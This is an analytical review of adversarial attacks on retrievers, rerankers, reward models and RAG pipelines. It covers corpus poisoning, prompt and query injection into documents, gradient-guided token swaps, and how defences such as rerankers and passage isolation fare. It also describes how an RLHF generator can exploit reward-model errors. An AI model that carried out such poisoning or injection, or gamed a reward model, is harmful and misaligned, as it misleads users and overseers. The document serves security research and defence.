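In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that a generator's safety depends largely on the context in which it is used. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They think the assumption that safety resides in the model leads people to devote substantial resources to testing models before release and repairing brittle safety training. An email asking a colleague to open an attachment, for example, may be office routine or phishing, depending on who sends it and what is attached, and the generator that drafts it may not have access to either fact. Safety engineers have long assessed systems in context. McDermid,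 Jia and Habli point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that these engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather.

The argument is weaker for text scoring models. A passage about trees doesn't answer a question about caffeine, no matter who wrote it or who is asking, so scoring it as relevant is the model's mistake. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the conditions of its use, which seems right here.

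### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. The team, which included staff from Meta and the security company Norton, then examined about 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's detector had been uncertain about in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

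Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so an attack that uses few queries may still take a lot of human work. Researchers seldom measure that work. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, they found only three that gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

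More recent work on security software supports the same conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) studies network intrusion detectors and argues that simple blind changes are the practical threat, because outsiders can neither see the gradients nor query the detector. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) measures the least effort needed to evade a detector. The median was close to the effort required for the easiest available change, and making changes harder helped only when it removed the dominant easy options. If this holds for search, hardening a reranker against token swaps will do little while a spammer can get the same result by pasting the query into a document.

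Still, the absence of recorded incidents is weak evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot prove that real attackers never compute gradients, and a company may not know how someone got past its filter. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search as GCG by trying random changes and keeping the best. Tamber and colleagues search this way with their string edits. The objection about gradients therefore counts against only one of their attack families, and the number of tries is a bigger problem for the others.

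Even that number can mislead. Published attacks on image classifiers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that they work less well against real cloud services, partly because of common mistakes in how researchers measured them.

### When robustness is worth its price

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), turn this way of thinking into a formula. Suppose a normal model has accuracy $A$, and a robust version gives up $z$ of that accuracy. A fraction $p$ of inputs are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$, and a mistake on an attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust one gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets ordinary inputs wrong. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models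 are equally good when

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a p=\big[c_n(1-p)+c_a p\big](1-A+z)$$

Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this reduces to $z=pA$. In the paper's example, the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. But the acceptable loss of accuracy depends heavily on the application. If a successful attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, it rises from about 1 percentage point to almost 9. If the two are equally harmful but 30% of inputs are attacks, it rises to 28.5 points.

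Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models, especially since training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. The results of Tamber and colleagues weaken that conclusion for text scoring. With their combined training, average effectiveness rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for retrievers and from 61.5 to 62.4 for rerankers, and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for reward models. The reward models' loss of 0.4 points would be worthwhile if about 0.6% of inputs were attacks, according to a formula that assumes much better protection than this training provides, so the true threshold is higher. Even so, a developer who can get some robustness with almost no loss of accuracy needs less evidence of an attacker to justify it.

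### Three attackers compared

The threat models for text scoring models and generators differ in more than the rate of attack. The table compares a spammer trying to raise a page in search results, a generator being trained against a reward model in RLHF, and a chat user trying to get a harmful answer.

| | Search spammer | Generator in RLHF | Malicious chat user |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Its own pages, but not the query or competing pages | The whole response, but not the prompt | Its own messages, but not the developer's instructions |
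| What it can observe | Where a page ranks, often after a delay | A numerical reward for each response | The response, usually at once; also the parameters if the model is downloadable |
| How many tries it gets | Few per page, though it can publish many pages | Several per prompt, throughout training | Many, until the provider limits or bans the account |
| Whether its text must read naturally | Yes, if people are meant to act on it | Only as far as the reward and the drift penalty require | No, unless a filter blocks odd text |
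| What a false alarm costs the defender | A useful page disappears from the results | A good response gets too little reward | A legitimate user gets a refusal |

Gilmer and colleagues give two reasons why such differences affect a defence. Losing an important email is worse than letting through spam, so designers of spam filters already weight the two mistakes differently. A social media site may also ban someone at the first prohibited upload, which makes an attack that needs thousands of tries unrealistic. RLHF has no equivalent of a ban, because the developer wants the generator to keep trying.

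The generator can exploit the reward model's errors without intending to. In the training runs of Tamber and colleagues, the generator writes four responses to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average of the four. Suppose the rewards are 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 2.1. The average is 1.3, so the differences are −0.3, −0.1, −0.4 and +0.8, and the update makes the fourth response more likely. That response may have been the best answer, or the reward model may overrate confident openings, in which case the generator starts to write them. The algorithm can't distinguish between these cases.

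With 50,000 prompts and four responses to each, a single pass would produce 200,000 scored attempts. The generator is also updated using gradients with respect to its own parameters, which requires only scores from the reward model.

On the other hand, the developer controls the generator that attacks the reward model. They can read every response, stop the run, raise the penalty for drift, or retrain the reward model on the errors that the generator has exposed. A search company has no such control over spammers. A reward model that would be far too weak against outside attackers may therefore be acceptable, as long as someone is watching the training run.

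Gilmer and colleagues define adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has *intentionally* designed to cause a mistake, which would exclude what happens in RLHF. But they also describe adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Goodhart's law requires only optimisation, so it applies whether a spammer or a training algorithm pushes a score away from the quality it is supposed to measure. This gives the unified view some support from within the security tradition.

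### What specialists in search have found

Studying one application closely can also reveal problems that involve no attacker. In search, people look mostly at the top of the results, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a 2025 survey, define robustness by what happens there. Let $R_M(f;D,K)$ be the quality of model $f$'s top $K$ results on test data $D$, according to some measure $M$. The model is robust if

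$$\big|R_M(f;D_{\text{test}},K)-R_M(f;D^{*}_{\text{test}},K)\big|\le\delta$$

where $D^{*}_{\text{test}}$ is unfamiliar data, such as attacked passages, a new subject area or a new kind of query. The acceptable change, $\delta$, depends on the application. The survey also asks for consistency across individual queries, since a good average can hide some very bad results.

This differs from the ordering test in ways a searcher would notice. When Tamber and colleagues edit an irrelevant passage or insert the query into it, they count the attack as a success only if the passage then ranks first. A planted page that reaches second place counts as a failure, although many people would see it. Their attacks also change only the passages, while in practice much of the trouble comes from queries that ordinary people type.

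*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) shows how large these problems can be. It tested eight dense retrievers and an older keyword method, BM25, on 30 datasets. ReasonEmbed, a retriever specialised for queries that require reasoning, came first on 9 of the 12 datasets in a benchmark of such queries. But after adjusting for the difficulty of each dataset, Li and colleagues estimate that it scored 0.2 out of 100 on queries asking how to do something and 0.8 on queries asking for advice, compared with 26.2 and 29.9 for BM25. They can't say what caused the failure. The raw scores also show a weakness. On a dataset of duplicate questions, ReasonEmbed scored 48.5, while every other dense retriever scored at least 81. This model can fail without any attack on the passages, so a test of such attacks might never reveal the problem.

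Changes to the query also had uneven effects. On one set of web searches, a typo cut the performance of three general-purpose retrievers built on large language models by 6% to 12%, and that of Contriever, an older model, by about 42%. Replacing a word with a synonym cut the performance of all the models by 22% to 27%. Anyone who tested only typos would conclude that the newer models had mostly solved the problem.

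Li and colleagues also planted 50 passages in collections of millions, using a gradient-guided attack with full access to each retriever. They counted a success when any of the passages reached the top 20 for a new query. Success rates were lowest against a retriever called GTE, at 0% on all three datasets, and highest against Contriever, at 89.3% to 99.5%. They link Contriever's weakness to its use of the dot product without dividing by the vectors' lengths, which lets an attacker raise a passage's score by making its vector longer. Rerankers and reward models don't compare vectors in this way, so they have no corresponding weakness. A common benchmark would show that Contriever is fragile, but only someone who knows retrievers would suspect the missing division as the cause.

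Specialists have also examined the trade-off between robustness and ranking quality. In another 2025 paper, Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, trained retrievers of different sizes on between 30,000 and 480,000 examples. They measured error on familiar and unfamiliar data, and fitted curves of the form

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{\eta}+\delta_0$$

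where $N$ is the number of training examples, $D$ and $\eta$ set how quickly the error falls, and $\delta_0$ is the error that more data cannot remove. They found that robustness depends more on the amount of data and ranking quality more on the size of the model. Their curves for English search bear out the first part: going from 30,000 to 480,000 examples lowers the error by about 0.18 on unfamiliar data and 0.09 on familiar data. The second part is less secure, because their English curves for model size are almost identical for the two kinds of data. The difference is clearer in Chinese.

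They estimate that improving a retriever with 7 billion parameters by 10% on both counts would take a model with 175 billion parameters and ten times the training data. This is a long extrapolation from experiments on models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Their alternative, which needs fewer resources, adjusts the balance between robustness and ranking quality during training. They report that it increases scaling efficiency by a factor of up to 2.5.

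A benchmark covering several roles might catch some of this. Tamber and colleagues, for example, also measured ordinary ranking quality. Poor generalisation is not unique to search either, since reward models also receive unfamiliar prompts. But choosing which kinds of query, document or prompt to include still takes knowledge of the application.

### Shared methods with separate budgets

Supporters of the unified view can reply that researchers can share attack methods and still give each attacker a realistic budget. Someone testing a search engine could leave out gradient-guided swaps and allow only a few hundred tries, while someone testing a reward model could allow hundreds of thousands. The experiments of Tamber and colleagues already do this in part. They include attacks that need no access to a model's parameters, and they record how many steps each attack took, so a single long run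 can also show what an attacker who stopped sooner would have achieved.

This answers much of the objection about access and the number of scores an attack needs. Against the retriever without adversarial training, the string-edit attack took about 63 steps on average, with 256 scores per step, or roughly 16,000 scores in total. A generator in RLHF can easily get that many scores, while a spammer who sees only rankings cannot.

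However, an automated search that is cut short is a poor model of a skilled person. The 320 queries that won the phishing contest would cover barely more than one step of that search. Phishing and search spam are different tasks, but the winners evidently relied on knowledge for much of what an automated attack finds by trial and error. Testing with a small query budget could therefore make a model look safe when skilled spammers could still fool it.

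With some effort, researchers can add other parts of a threat model to the shared method. For example, they could require every edited page to keep its advertisement, and let the attacker write a page from scratch. They would also need to consider the harm from false alarms when choosing how strongly to train the defence, and to test separately for failures like ReasonEmbed's.

The budget is harder to set because it often depends on the rest of the product. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook's spam defences work in layers, the first of which are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision draws on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer may not learn which change affected the decision. Whether an attacker gets 300 useful tries or 16,000 therefore depends on the whole system and can't be determined by testing the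 classifier alone.

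## The case for testing the assembled system

In a test of the assembled system, an attack counts as successful only if the planted text gets through every stage and changes the final answer. Several research teams have measured attacks this way, and their results often differ sharply from what tests of single components would suggest.

### Two conditions for a planted text

The usual formulation of the problem comes from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and adds a few texts to the collection. Each text must rank among the retriever's top results and lead the generator to give the false answer.

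These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would have a vector very close to the question's, but it would contain no answer. A false statement about OpenAI might mislead the generator, but the retriever may rank other passages higher. Zou, Geng and colleagues therefore write each text in two parts, one for each condition. An attacker without access to the retriever uses the question as the first part. With five such texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

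To succeed, an attack text must both be retrieved and steer the generator. The gibberish passages that Zhong and colleagues made in 2023 ranked highly in dense retrievers, but Zou, Geng and colleagues found them ineffective at getting a generator to give a chosen answer. Malicious instructions hidden in documents can have the opposite problem. Earlier tests often gave such instructions directly to the generator, but when Chang, Bao and colleagues planted one in each of 11 search collections for *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), the retriever never returned it in the top five for ordinary queries. A test of the generator alone would have shown a serious weakness that a test of the whole system would not.

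That second result would have been falsely reassuring, however. Chang and colleagues then added a short prefix, optimised using only the outputs of the retriever's embedding model. On seven of the collections, five to ten tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval, for as little as $0.21 per query. Once the retriever returned the text, most of the 11 generators they tested followed it. A low success rate for the whole system may only mean that nobody has optimised the attack against the stage that is blocking it.

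### Multiplying the stages

Let $R$ be the event that the retriever finds the planted text, $K$ the event that the reranker passes it to the generator, and $G$ the event that the generator gives the attacker's answer. If the generator gives that answer only when it has read the text, then

$$P(\text{success})=P(R)\times P(K\mid R)\times P(G\mid R,K)$$

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) record three events of this kind for every query to see where each attack fails.

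The last factor is the generator's failure rate on texts that have already passed the retriever and the reranker. Component tests usually measure a different rate, such as the generator's failure rate on every text the researcher supplies. Suppose an attacker writes one text for each of 100 questions. The retriever finds 80 of the texts, and the generator gives the false answer for 80 when it receives them directly. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, 64 texts would be retrieved and produce the false answer. The true number could be anywhere from 60 to 80, depending on how much the two sets of questions overlap. It could even be zero if the two tests used different texts.

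The factors are probably related, for two reasons. First, the same words have to work at every stage, and a sentence that helps mislead the generator may move the text's vector away from the query. Second, when the collection holds many good passages on a question, they compete with the planted text for a place in the results, and the ones that get in also give the generator the right answer.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the success of a poisoning attack depends heavily on how many correct texts the collection contains. The benchmark runs 13 attacks and 7 defences on five question-answering datasets, and on two enlarged versions of each that contain more correct texts. In the original Natural Questions collection, the top five results for most questions include only one correct text, which leaves room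 for planted ones. The success rate of the simpler form of PoisonedRAG was 62% there, 11% in the first enlarged version and 3% in the second. The retrieval score for the planted texts fell less steeply, from 0.96 to 0.48 and then 0.19, so the generator probably also became harder to mislead once it had more correct texts to read. Some of the high success rates in earlier work therefore reflect collections with very few correct passages.

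### Optimising against two models at once

An attacker who knows about both conditions can work on them together. *Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the GCG search so that each swap takes account of both the retriever and the generator. Each model can supply the table of estimated swap effects that GCG uses, but the entries in the two tables don't correspond because the models have different vocabularies and may split the same word into different pieces.

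Wang and colleagues deal with the vocabularies first. Using the tokens that both models share, they train a small network to translate the generator's embeddings into the retriever's space, and then express each retriever token as a weighted mixture of generator tokens. To deal with the different pieces, they spread the retriever's gradient for each token over its characters, and average it again over the characters in each generator token. The two tables then have the same shape, and the attack can combine them:

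$$G_{\text{joint}}=(1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{gen}}+\alpha\,G_{\text{ret}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Here $m$ is the planted text's lead over the best genuine passage, in units of the average gap between neighbouring search results. Wang and colleagues want the weight to adapt so that the text keeps its place in the ranking. The formula as printed seems to do the reverse, since it gives the retriever a weight of 0.88 when the text is two gaps ahead and 0.12 when it is two gaps behind. The paper may contain a sign error, or the method may work for a reason other than the one stated.

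With one planted text per question, Wang and colleagues report that attacking both stages simultaneously raises success rates over earlier methods by 5 percentage points on average and 25 points at most. The largest gain is over an attack that optimises the text for the generator alone. LIAR, an earlier attack that alternates between the two models, was never more than 9 points behind. When Wang and colleagues gave LIAR twice as many steps, it came within about 2 points in every comparison and was ahead in one. So most of the benefit comes from targeting both stages, and a smaller part from doing so simultaneously.

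The product formula helps to explain the 25 points. On Natural Questions, with Contriever as the retriever, optimising for the generator alone left the planted text in the top five for 72% of questions. The generator gave the false answer for 70% or 72% of all questions, depending on the model, so nearly every planted text that was retrieved produced the false answer. Joint optimisation raised retrieval to 99% and success to between 92% and 95%. Because the generator had almost no room to do worse on the texts it received, the whole improvement came from retrieving them more often.

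Wang and colleagues also argue that changes made for one stage can undo progress at the other. Their evidence for this is fairly weak. They give retrieval rates before optimisation only for MS MARCO, a set of Bing queries. Optimising for the generator alone lowered the rate from 98% to about 96% with one retriever and raised it from 70% to about 74% with another.

The attack needs the parameters of both models and access to the passages that the retriever returns. When Wang and colleagues replaced the real passages with invented ones during optimisation, the success rate on MS MARCO with Contriever and Llama 3 fell from 94% to 62%. The rate for text without any optimisation was 51%, so about three quarters of the gain from optimisation depended on knowing which passages the planted text would compete with.

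The highest reported success rate on unseen models is 57%, but the detailed results are more modest. Texts optimised for Llama 3 succeeded 41% of the time on Qwen2, compared with 27% for texts without optimisation. Texts optimised for Qwen2 also succeeded 41% of the time on Llama 3, compared with 31% without optimisation. On GPT-4o, optimisation raised the success rate by 2 percentage points.

### What a reranker changes

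Neither of those attacks had to get past a reranker. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) tested an attack on a system that has one. The attack takes the passage that already ranks first for a question, edits it using the retriever's gradients while keeping it fluent, and has a language model continue it with a sentence that states the false answer. The results are clearer evidence of a conflict between the stages. When Qian added the false sentence without the edits, the passage stayed in the top ten for only 38.2% of questions, compared with 84.6% with the edits.

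The generator then endorsed the false answer for 57.5% of questions, according to GPT-4 acting as a judge. Adding a small reranker cut the planted passage's presence in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and cut manipulation from 57.5% to 46.8%. If manipulation requires retrieval, the success rate among retrieved passages was

$$\frac{57.5}{84.6}\approx 68\%\quad\text{without the reranker, and}\quad\frac{46.8}{73.2}\approx 64\%\quad\text{with it.}$$

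The reranker kept some planted passages out, but those that got through were almost as effective as before. Even this small difference may come from the choice of denominator, since the generator read only the top five passages. Dividing by how often planted passages reached the top five gives about 75% with or without the reranker. The table repeats this calculation for Qian's other defences. Hybrid search combines a dense retriever with keyword matching. Under passage isolation, the generator answers from each passage separately and the system takes a majority vote.

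| Pipeline | Planted passage in top five | Answer manipulated | Manipulated ÷ in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 76.8% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Dense retriever, reranker | 62.4% | 46.8% | 75% |
| Hybrid search | 68.1% | 52.3% | 77% |
| Hybrid search, reranker | 54.7% | 41.5% | 76% |
| Dense retriever, isolation | 76.8% | 38.2% | 50% |
| Hybrid search, reranker, isolation | 54.7% | 25.6% | 47% |

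Hybrid search and reranking reduce the attacker's chance of reaching the generator, while isolation protects the generator from attacks that reach it. Because these defenses act on different factors, a developer could have predicted their combined effect quite well. Multiplying 54.7% by the 50% measured for isolation alone gives about 27%, close to the measured rate of 25.6%, so the stages behaved almost independently in this case.

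The assumption that manipulation requires retrieval is only approximately true. When Qian planted the edited passage without the false sentence, the judge still counted 21.3% of answers as manipulated, so some successes did not depend on the planted claim. If that rate also applied whenever the planted passage missed the top five, the first two figures in the last column would be about 68% and 62%, and slightly more of the effect would be attributable to the reranker.

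A reranker therefore helps as a defence but leaves most of the risk. Larger rerankers did somewhat better, reducing presence in the top ten to about 68%. An attacker can also adapt to the reranker. When Qian added the small reranker's score to the attack's objective, presence in the top ten rose from 73.2% to 79.4% and manipulation from 46.8% to 51.2%, but each passage took 42 minutes to make instead of 15. Qian did not try this against the larger rerankers.

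The near-independence also does not hold when the collection grows. As the collection grew from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the share of planted passages in the top ten fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and the manipulation rate fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. The success rate among retrieved planted passages therefore dropped from about 69% to 56%, as one would expect if genuine passages compete with the planted one at both stages.

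Qian also tested passages made for Contriever, unchanged, on five other retrievers. On average, the passages reached the top ten for 64.7% of questions and manipulated 39.3% of answers. They did far better than Zhong and colleagues' passages, probably because Qian's attack starts with a relevant passage.

Some rerankers make attacks more successful. Yin and colleagues tested attacks meant to get a product into a shopping assistant's three recommendations. Their reranker was a language model that ordered ten product descriptions. Reranking raised attack success by an average of 16.5 points compared with passing all ten descriptions straight to the generator. Passing on only the top five after reranking lowered it by 4.6 points. Qian's reranker can only return a score for a passage, while a language model prompted to rank products may follow an instruction in one of the descriptions. Yin and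 colleagues also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, as both reranker and generator, partly because it was known to be vulnerable. Text that misleads the reranker is then likely to mislead the generator too, so their figure may overstate the effect in systems that use two different models.

In their experiments, the retriever did more to protect the system. About a fifth of the attacked descriptions that originally ranked tenth dropped out of the top ten once the retriever processed the altered text. The attack that tells the model to ignore its task had been the strongest when the researchers held the search results fixed, but the retriever still returned only 59% of the descriptions altered this way, because the added text diluted the product information. The gradient-based attacks ended with success rates below 2%.

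Most systems split documents into chunks before indexing them, which can defeat an attack because it may separate the part written for the retriever from the part written for the generator. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the query survives in its best chunk. For the Joint-GCG attack, the median was 30% with chunks of 128 tokens, well under the 70% at which rerankers reliably kept a chunk. They report that many existing attacks became much weaker after reranking, even when the retriever had ranked the planted text highly. When they optimised documents for the retriever, the reranker and shifting chunk boundaries together, the median rose to 81% and the attack succeeded substantially more often than the earlier ones.

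### Choosing a system to test

These reversals are a good argument for testing whole systems, but they also show that a test of one system may be a poor guide to the next. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) still describes the reranker as an optional stage. In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) reviewed three popular toolkits for building RAG systems and listed typical settings for each component. Five chunk sizes, four retrievers, four choices of reranker (including none) and five generators already make 400 systems. Most attacks in their tests settled at a success rate of around 40%, and a higher rank did not reliably produce a successful attack. Changing the settings made little difference, except for a combination that also made the system much less useful. This gives some hope that results from a few systems will generalise, although the later results on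 chunking and language-model rerankers suggest caution.

A benchmark's planted texts can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning. At least eight used planted texts that contain the target question word for word, as the texts produced by PoisonedRAG's released code do. A filter can catch such texts by detecting the repeated question, which an attacker could leave out. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's own texts and changed nothing else, the retriever still found 93% of them, and the share that the RAGuard filter missed rose from 19% to 76%.

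Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report how often the defence blocked harmless documents at the setting its designers would deploy. This omission can make a defence look much better than it is. In the benchmark of Zhang, Xin and colleagues, the TrustRAG defence cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 5% on Natural Questions, but Kumar and Sahaym found that TrustRAG's first filtering stage also discarded about 24% of harmless documents.

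### Consequences for unified study

The system results are evidence against using the ordering test to measure danger. The muddled passage about coffee poisoning fooled the reranker, but a generator that reads it may still answer the caffeine question correctly. The test can also understate the danger, because it counts a passage that only reaches fifth place as a failed attack, even though that passage can still mislead a generator that reads the top five passages.

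On the other hand, the attacks that worked best on whole systems depend on treating different roles alike. Wang and colleagues can add the retriever's gradients to the generator's only because both describe how a number changes when the text changes. Qian adapted to the reranker by adding its score to the retriever's. A demanding test of a whole system will probably need the kind of shared methods that Tamber and colleagues propose.

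Component tests are also still needed to find out why a system fails. A developer can't tell from a manipulation rate of 46.8% whether to replace the reranker or the generator. Qian's figures are useful because they also include the retrieval rate. A company that releases a retriever for others to use has no assembled system to test. It can measure how often planted texts reach the top five or ten and leave its customers to measure the rest.

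The case for testing the assembled system applies least well to reward models. For a reward model, the assembled system is the training run, and researchers need to examine the generator it produces.

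## Do the same attacks work on every role?

To learn whether one attack method works in every role, researchers have to run it against several components and compare the results, because tests of whole systems can't show this. Tamber and colleagues did so with a retriever, a reranker and a reward model, none of which had yet been adversarially trained.

### One search against three models

The retriever was a version of E5 with about 110 million parameters, the reranker was a Qwen3 model with 600 million, and the reward model was a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. To attack the retriever and the reranker, the team used 97 web queries from the 2019 and 2020 rounds of TREC Deep Learning, an evaluation of search systems with human relevance grades. For each query, they took three passages that assessors had graded 0 and tried to edit each one until it ranked first. To attack the reward model,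 they took 100 prompts from the RewardBench 2 benchmark and tried to edit each of the three rejected responses until it outscored the chosen one. Each attack was therefore tried about 300 times in each role.

Every attempt used the search procedure described earlier, with 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. Sentence injection added random sentences from web pages and Wikipedia to good passages and responses, some unchanged and others blended in by a language model.

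The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| String edits | 99.7% (63) | 94.2% (122) | 93.3% (98) |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 100% (16) | 97.9% (62) | 95.3% (94) |
| Masked-model swaps | 100% (34) | 93.8% (88) | 99.3% (49) |
| Sentence injection | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.33% |
| Query injection | 4.31% | 3.08% | not tested |

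This is strong evidence that attacks using edits and swaps recur across roles. All three methods succeeded at least 93% of the time in every role, and the researchers only had to change which score the search was meant to raise. Even random typos worked when the search was long enough.

With success rates this high, the number of steps is more informative. Tamber and colleagues count each failed attempt as 512 steps, which raises some of the averages considerably. Excluding failures, string edits took roughly 98 steps against the reranker and 68 against the reward model.

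White-box access helped much more against the retriever than against the reward model. Gradient-guided swaps needed about a quarter as many steps as string edits against the retriever, but almost as many against the reward model, so an attacker who knew all of the reward model's parameters gained little over one who saw only its scores. Masked-model swaps took about half as many steps against the reward model as either of the other attacks, perhaps partly because they can make a bad response better, as they did with the guide to generating slurs.

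Tamber and colleagues also attacked the retriever and the reranker using the same caffeine query and passage about trees, changing only the second half of the passage. Gradient-guided swaps took 40 edits to fool the retriever and 127 to fool the reranker, which fits the averages. String edits took 407 for the retriever and 158 for the reranker, the reverse of the average pattern, so a single example is a poor guide to which model is more robust.

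Sentence injection succeeded about 13 times as often against the retriever as against the reward model.

### Role, size and training

The experiment can't establish that reward models are naturally good at noticing irrelevant sentences, because the models differ in much more than their role. The retriever is the smallest model and has a different architecture, while the reward model is the largest.

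The attacker's task also differs, because an edited passage must outscore many more competitors than an edited response does. However, filtering the reward model's prompts probably removed the comparisons with the smallest margins.

Sentence injection allows a fairer comparison because success means the same thing in every role: the score rises. The gap may still come from the training data. People comparing two chat responses have good reason to reject one with a stray advertisement, so a reward model can learn from their choices that such text is bad. Training data for search mostly contrast relevant passages with irrelevant ones, and may include few relevant passages spoiled by an inserted sentence.

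To isolate the effect of role, researchers would have to train all three kinds of model from the same starting point. The Qwen3 retrievers and rerankers share their underlying language models, so they would allow a cleaner comparison of those two roles.

Some evidence on size and training comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models that their developers trained on 26 million preference pairs. As far as Tamber and colleagues know, the family has had no adversarial training. They attacked three sizes, all built on Llama models:

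| Attack | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| String edits | 86.0% (198) | 57.3% (347) | 84.0% (215) |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 86.3% (230) | 68.3% (308) | 88.0% (166) |
| Masked-model swaps | 95.0% (111) | 89.7% (180) | 93.7% (118) |
| Sentence injection | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

Larger models were not consistently more robust. The 3-billion-parameter model resisted edits and swaps best, while sentence injection succeeded more often as model size increased. With only one model at each size, it is hard to say whether the 3-billion model did best on edits and swaps because of its size or because its training run happened to go well.

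Tamber and colleagues also trained their own reward model, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the Skywork reward model in the middle column but using far fewer preference pairs. String edits succeeded 93.3% of the time against their own model and 57.3% against Skywork's, and the average number of steps rose from 98 to 347. The gap between these two reward models is much wider than the gap between any two roles in the first table, so how a developer trains a model can matter more for these attacks than which role it fills.

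### Inserted queries and inserted sentences

Tamber and Lin (2025) tested content injection on a wider range of models: five retrievers, four rerankers and two LLM judges. They used the same two sets of TREC queries. For each query, they inserted the query or its main terms into five random passages and five strings of scrambled words. They also inserted random sentences into relevant passages, and varied the number and position of insertions.

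The table shows how often the altered passage reached the top five (for retrievers and rerankers) or received the highest grade (for judges). Ranges run from the least to the most vulnerable model. The query columns are for random passages, with the insertions at the start.

| | Query, once | Query, three times | Sentence at start | Sentence at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrievers | 0–18% | 34–47% | 33–66% | 54–84% |
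| Rerankers | 9–37% | 43–61% | 42–74% | 88–97% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0% | 0% | 53% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) as judge | 0.6% | 0.2% | 23% | 18% |

Query injection, which repeats the query three times in an unrelated passage, can get that passage into the top five about half the time, but it almost never earns a high grade from either judge. Testing only this attack would have made the judges look nearly immune. With sentence injection, GPT-4o gave top marks to as many as half of the altered passages.

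The position of the added sentence also had opposite effects. Retrievers and rerankers were easier to fool with a sentence at the end of the passage, while GPT-4o was easier to fool with one at the start. Llama also gave more top grades with the sentence at the start than at the end, although the middle was slightly worse than either. Adding a second unrelated sentence cut the share of altered passages in the top five from 34% to 16% for one retriever, BGE-base, as one would hope, but slightly raised GPT-4o's rate of top grades, from 53% to 56%. Tamber and Lin call these results counterintuitive and don't explain them.

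GPT-4o was somewhat sensitive to the content of the inserted sentences. Its rate of top grades fell from 63% with random sentences to 41% with potentially hateful ones of similar length. But hateful sentences were slightly more successful than random ones against all five retrievers.

The attacker adds the altered passage to the collection and leaves the original there, so the altered one ranks first only if it outscores its own original, which was already the top result. This is why MonoT5-large, a reranker, put 88% of passages with a sentence added at the end in its top five but only 1.4% in first place. Passages written by GPT-4o seemed much more dangerous than passages from the collection. For the MiniLM reranker, 50-word generated passages with a sentence at the start ranked first 36% of the time, compared with 0.4% for altered passages from the collection, but the top-five rate rose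 only from 63% to 69%. Tamber and Lin suggest that generated passages do well because they are coherent and complete, but part of the jump in the first-place rate is probably because they have no unaltered original to compete with.

That explanation can't apply to judges, because they grade each passage separately. GPT-4o gave the highest grade to 93% of the 50-word generated passages and all of the 200-word ones, even though each began with an unrelated sentence. An attacker who can write a good answer to the query can therefore easily get a high grade for an advertisement attached to that answer.

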